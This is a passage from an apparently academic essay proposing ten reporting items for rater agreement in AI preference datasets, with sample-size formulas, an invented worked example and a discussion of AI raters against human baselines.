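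In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a standard description of the people behind a dataset. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab was still maintaining the format in its *Data Statements Guide III* (2024). *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, is a broader list of questions, including how much crowdworkers earned and where to find the raw data. Of these guides, *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) comes closest to what preference data need, with questions about the exact instructions, the choice of raters, patterns of disagreement, and how individual responses became final labels. But developers answer in their own words and don't have to report any statistics.

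*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) objects that nobody can score the open-ended answers in datasheets. It proposes DataRubrics, which has fixed categories for whether the raters were experts, non-experts or AI models, and whether they had instructions, scoring rubrics and examples. The paper mentions rater agreement as a possible sign of quality but provides no field for its value. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi et al., 2025), a set of 143 indicators, includes rater agreement, but an auditor checks only whether the documentation mentions it, so a dataset with an alpha of 0.10 would do as well on that indicator as one with 0.90.

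Many authors in language processing also have to complete the Responsible NLP checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the main conferences. Its five questions about human raters cover their instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics review, and demographics, but not agreement between raters.

In the table, "mention" means that an assessor records only whether the information exists.

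| Information about raters | GRRAS | *Datasheets for Datasets* | *CrowdWorkSheets* | ACL Rolling Review | Winata and colleagues | Hutiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mention | Mention |
| Background | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mention |
| Pay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mention |
| Overlap sample | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mention |
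| Agreement statistic | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Mention |
| Margin of error for agreement | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Repeat judgements by the same rater | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agreement before and after filtering | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Individual labels | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Two disclosure laws also don't require AI developers to report how many raters judged each item or how well the raters agreed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. The template deals mainly with data sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections, web crawling, users and synthetic data. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe the types of labels in their training data and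 say whether they cleaned or processed the data.

### Ten items to report

The ten items below draw on these instruments, Lombard and colleagues' list for content analysis, and the problems in the datasets. No conference, company or regulator has adopted them. Items 1 to 5, 7 and 10 are required, and items 6 and 8 are desirable. Item 9 is required of anyone who releases the dataset and desirable for everyone else.

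1. The instructions exactly as raters saw them, with the dates of any changes, and whether each question called for a rule or an opinion. An alpha of 0.40 is a problem only if raters were applying a rule. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified the same 100 texts twice, and a clearer codebook raised alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. (They had written the new codebook themselves, which probably helped.)

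2. The size of the overlap sample and how the developer drew it. A random draw before labelling starts prevents anyone from picking easy comparisons afterwards, and raters shouldn't know which comparisons will get a second judgement. The statisticians behind *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* also advise settling such questions before an investigation begins, because it may otherwise not collect the data it needs.

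3. Alpha on the raw labels, with its level of measurement (nominal, ordinal or interval) and a 95% interval, beside percent agreement and the share of each label. Agreement and reliability are different properties, and a reader needs both. In two of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues tested, pairs of raters agreed on 88% and 90% of texts, but alpha was 0.73 for the first and 0.37 for the second. The published figures imply that about a third of the labels were positive in the first task and only about 9% in the second.

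4. The same figures after filtering, with the filtering rule and the share of comparisons removed. A filter that keeps only matching judgements can give even coin-tossers an alpha of 1, so the filtered figure means little on its own.

5. Alpha and percent agreement for each type of task. A respectable overall figure can hide a type of prompt on which raters hardly agree at all.

6. A retest subset, in which raters judge some comparisons again in a later session. Without one, nobody can tell raters with settled but opposing opinions from raters who choose almost at random. For opinion questions, this is the first desirable item to add. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend equivalent items with different wording, to find preferences that depend on how a question is put.

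7. The number of raters, their recruitment, screening, training, pay, languages and countries, and how concentrated the labels are. Another team needs this information to find similar people. Countries should come with their share of the labels, not only of the raters, because a few prolific people can dominate a dataset.

8. Agreement within and between groups of raters, where there are enough pairs to estimate it. A high alpha may only mean that the developer recruited people who think alike.

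9. Individual labels, with a random code for each rater. Other researchers can then calculate statistics that the developer left out, and check whether particular raters favour long answers or reverse their labels by mistake.

10. Any use of AI in labelling, including suggestions shown to raters, AI-made labels and AI filters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for the exact model and version, the prompts, the settings and the method of validation. If AI made any of the labels, the developer should also report how well people agree with each other on the same items.

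For each item, a developer could also answer "not measured" or "withheld". The distinction matters because a company that withholds its alpha is in a very different position from one that has never calculated it.

### How many comparisons need a second rater

If two raters judge the same N comparisons, the two options are chosen equally often, and the raters agree on a share A of the comparisons, then alpha is about 2A − 1 and its standard error is about 2√(A(1 − A)/N). Uncertainty about chance disagreement adds almost nothing to this error. Chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of labels given to one option, and it barely changes near an even split. It is 0.5 when the labels split 50–50 and 0.4992 when they split 52–48.

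The 95% margin of error, m, is 1.96 standard errors:

m = 3.92 × √(A(1 − A) / N)

Solving for N gives

N = 15.37 × A(1 − A) / m²

For 73% agreement and a margin of 0.05, N is 15.37 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.0025, or about 1,210. The developer was already paying for one label on each of these comparisons, so it needs only about 1,210 more, which is 3% more labels for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons.

| Percent agreement | Approximate alpha | Comparisons for a margin of 0.05 | Comparisons for a margin of 0.10 |
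|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1,480 | 370 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 1,210 | 300 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 980 | 250 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 550 | 140 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the whole dataset. The same 1,210 labels would add 12% to a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, but less than 0.1% to the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2. If a developer draws 300 comparisons from each of four task types, alpha will have a margin of error of about 0.10 for each type and about 0.05 overall.

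A larger sample is needed when several comparisons come from the same conversation or ranking, because they aren't independent evidence. If each conversation supplies four comparisons and their agreement has a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.063. A larger sample is also needed when a developer wants to generalise to other raters. The formula covers only uncertainty about the comparisons, so the overlap sample should include many different pairs of raters, and a bootstrap that also resamples raters will give an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

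The third is a rare label. If 5% of safety labels are "unsafe" and alpha is 0.50, a margin of 0.05 takes about 6,100 items, compared with 1,150 for evenly used labels. Oversampling answers that are likely to be unsafe takes far fewer items. Oster and colleagues similarly oversampled biopsies with two uncommon, hard-to-recognise diagnoses, and planned to adjust the results for how common each diagnosis is in practice.

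A retest subset can be smaller. If raters repeat 85% of their choices, 300 repeats give that percentage a margin of about four points.

### A completed form

The form below describes an invented dataset of 40,000 comparisons between answers from AI assistants, in English and Spanish, without a tie option.

| Item | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | Core | Full text attached, no changes during labelling. Rule for factual questions and risky requests, opinion for writing and advice |
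| 2. Overlap sample | Core | 1,200 comparisons, 300 drawn at random from each task type before labelling. Raters didn't know which they were |
| 3. Raw labels | Core | Nominal alpha 0.46 (0.41 to 0.51), agreement 73%, weighted by task type. Raters chose the first answer 51% of the time |
| 4. After filtering | Core | Filter removed the 15% of comparisons that the first rater marked "almost no difference". Alpha 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58), agreement 76% |
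| 5. Alpha by task type | Core | Factual questions (40% of the data) 0.62 ± 0.09; writing (30%) 0.32 ± 0.11; advice (20%) 0.32 ± 0.11; risky requests (10%) 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| 6. Retest | Desirable | 300 comparisons, one week later. Same choice in 85% (81% to 89%) |
| 7. Raters | Core | 120 people, hired by a vendor through job advertisements after an attention test. Two hours of training, $15 to $25 an hour. Share of labels: United States 60%, Mexico 25%, Spain 15%. The 12 most active raters produced 38% |
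| 8. Groups | Desirable | Comparisons in Spanish: two Mexican raters agreed on 139 of 188 (74%), a Mexican and a Spanish rater on 155 of 225 (69%). Only 67 pairs of Spanish raters, too few to report |
| 9. Individual labels | Required on release | All 41,500, with random rater codes and no demographic data |
| 10. AI in labelling | Core | None. The vendor banned AI tools and disabled copying and pasting |

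The overall alpha of 0.46 is the least useful number here. Raters had a rule for factual questions, so their alpha of 0.62 on these questions suggests that the codebook or the training needs work. Even the top of its interval, 0.71, is well below 0.80. The alpha of 0.32 for writing is lower but less worrying, because raters were giving their own opinions.

The retest gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement reflects differences of opinion. Raters disagreed with each other on 27% of comparisons and reversed their own choices on 15%. Lasting differences between people can therefore account for at most about 12 percentage points of disagreement, give or take five. The developer would need more repeated comparisons to make the same calculation for writing alone.

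The filter in this example uses only the first rater's confidence, so the second rater's choice remains an independent check. Agreement rose from 73% to 76% after filtering, which means raters agreed on only about 56% of the comparisons the filter removed. Removing them was reasonable because that rate is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The five-point difference between Mexican and Spanish raters is inconclusive because its standard error is about 4.5 points. The developer would need about 620 pairs of each kind to measure such a gap to within five points, so agreement between groups is listed as desirable rather than required.

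The second judgements and repeats come to 1,500 extra labels, or 3.75%. At $2 a label, they would add $3,000 to a bill of $80,000.

### AI raters need a human baseline

Developers commonly judge AI raters by how often they agree with people. Nakamura and colleagues show why that figure is hard to interpret on its own. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently labelled every text, and 13 language models did the same using the same codebooks. The table omits the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse than the others.

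| Tasks | Average alpha between people | Average alpha between each model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

An alpha of 0.44 between a model and people would be well below the human standard in the first group of tasks and well above it in the second. If a developer publishes only the 0.44, readers cannot tell whether the model is a poor rater or people also disagree on the task.

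The results for individual texts support the same conclusion. In the first group, the models matched a third person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. In the second group, the figures were 81% and 65%. Many of the models' apparent errors therefore occur on texts that people also disagree about.

The models' advantage in the second group is less impressive than it looks. Nakamura and colleagues sorted the tasks by each task's measured human agreement, and with only 100 texts per task, some probably fell into the lower group partly by chance, which would make the human average there slightly too low. A model that usually sides with the majority can also match individual people more often than they match each other, as the earlier calculation of a reward model's ceiling showed.

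The choice of people for the baseline matters too. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three students less than the recent models did. Almost any model would look good compared with careless raters. But the three students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team might have set a higher standard.

A developer should have at least two people judge a random sample of the comparisons that the AI judged, using the same instructions. The developer should then report both the agreement between people and the agreement between the AI and individual people. Comparing the AI with a majority vote instead would make its agreement look too high relative to the agreement between people.

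Even a good result would leave two questions open. The 14 tasks required people to apply definitions, so they don't show whether a model can stand in for people giving their own opinions. Agreement also can't reveal a bias that people and models share.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest having people review the texts on which several models disagree. Where more than one label is still defensible after the review, they calculate the result both ways. Suppose a new model and an old one compete on 1,000 comparisons, 200 of which are ambiguous, and the new model wins 480 of the other 800. Its overall win rate is then between 48% and 68%, depending on which model wins the ambiguous comparisons. Reporting only its 60% win rate on the unambiguous ones would hide the possibility that the new model is not better.

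### Objections to a standard

Privacy is the most serious objection, because random codes don't make raters anonymous. In the invented dataset, suppose the developer published each rater's country (three options), gender (two), age band (five) and whether they had a degree. That makes 60 combinations for 120 people. Even if each rater were equally likely to have any combination, about 16 of them would be the only person in theirs, and anyone who knew one of them could look up all of that person's labels.

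Item 9 therefore requires codes but no demographic details. The developer can calculate agreement between groups privately and publish only the results, leaving out small groups. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that reporting rules shouldn't pressure researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. Codes can also help raters. *CrowdWorkSheets* asks whether raters can later withdraw their data, and a developer can remove a rater's labels only if it can find them. Raters may still reveal who they are in prompts they write, so those prompts need checking before release.

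The core items leave out details that companies may object to disclosing because their contracts with data vendors are confidential. They don't require a vendor's name, its prices or more than a general description of how it recruits staff, though OpenAI and NVIDIA named their vendors anyway. Before signing a contract, a developer can also negotiate the right to publish agreement figures, and it can mark whatever remains confidential as "withheld".

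Cost is a weaker objection for most datasets. The money for 1,200 second judgements could instead buy 1,200 new comparisons, but having 3% less data increases random error in a reward model's estimates by only about 1.5%. The doubly judged comparisons are also useful for training. The objection is stronger when judgements are slow. Professionals spent over an hour on each comparison in OpenAI's GDPval, so 1,200 second judgements would take more than 1,200 hours. A sample of 300 with a margin of 0.10 would be a sensible compromise there.

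The ten items set no minimum alpha because a required minimum could make the data worse. If conferences or customers demanded 0.80, developers could reach it by deleting disputed comparisons, dismissing raters with unusual views or choosing pairs with an obvious winner. A low alpha with a clear explanation satisfies the standard. Developers may still set a threshold for their own purposes, preferably before they see the results. Even without a required minimum, they have some incentive to look good, so the standard requires a random sample and unfiltered figures.

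The last objection is that checklists change little. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement after the ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, and authors may answer "No" to any question if they give a reason. But the checklist has never included a question about agreement. The share of tasks with published guidelines, which it covers, roughly doubled between the two halves of the audit, while the share with an agreement statistic rose by about a fifth. This suggests that specific questions help, but the evidence is weak because guidelines were one of the hardest items to code reliably. Oster and colleagues, writing about medicine, cite research showing that formal guidelines improve reporting.

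Making completed checklists public may also make authors more careful. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that readers would be able to see the checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025. The audit ends in 2025, too soon to show whether this had an effect.

Numbers in fixed fields would be harder to fudge than written answers, and easier to find. Winata and colleagues had experts extract information about raters and quality checks from dataset papers. Of the 100 entries they rechecked, 26% were wrong, even though a second expert had already reviewed them. In 2025, NeurIPS began requiring machine-readable descriptions for papers in its datasets track. If those descriptions had a field for alpha on raw labels, anyone comparing datasets would notice when it was blank.

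Buyers of preference data have more power than conference organisers. A company that receives weekly batches from a vendor can write items 2 to 4 into the contract and calculate alpha on each batch. It would then know within a week or two if a codebook was unclear, while there was still time to rewrite it.
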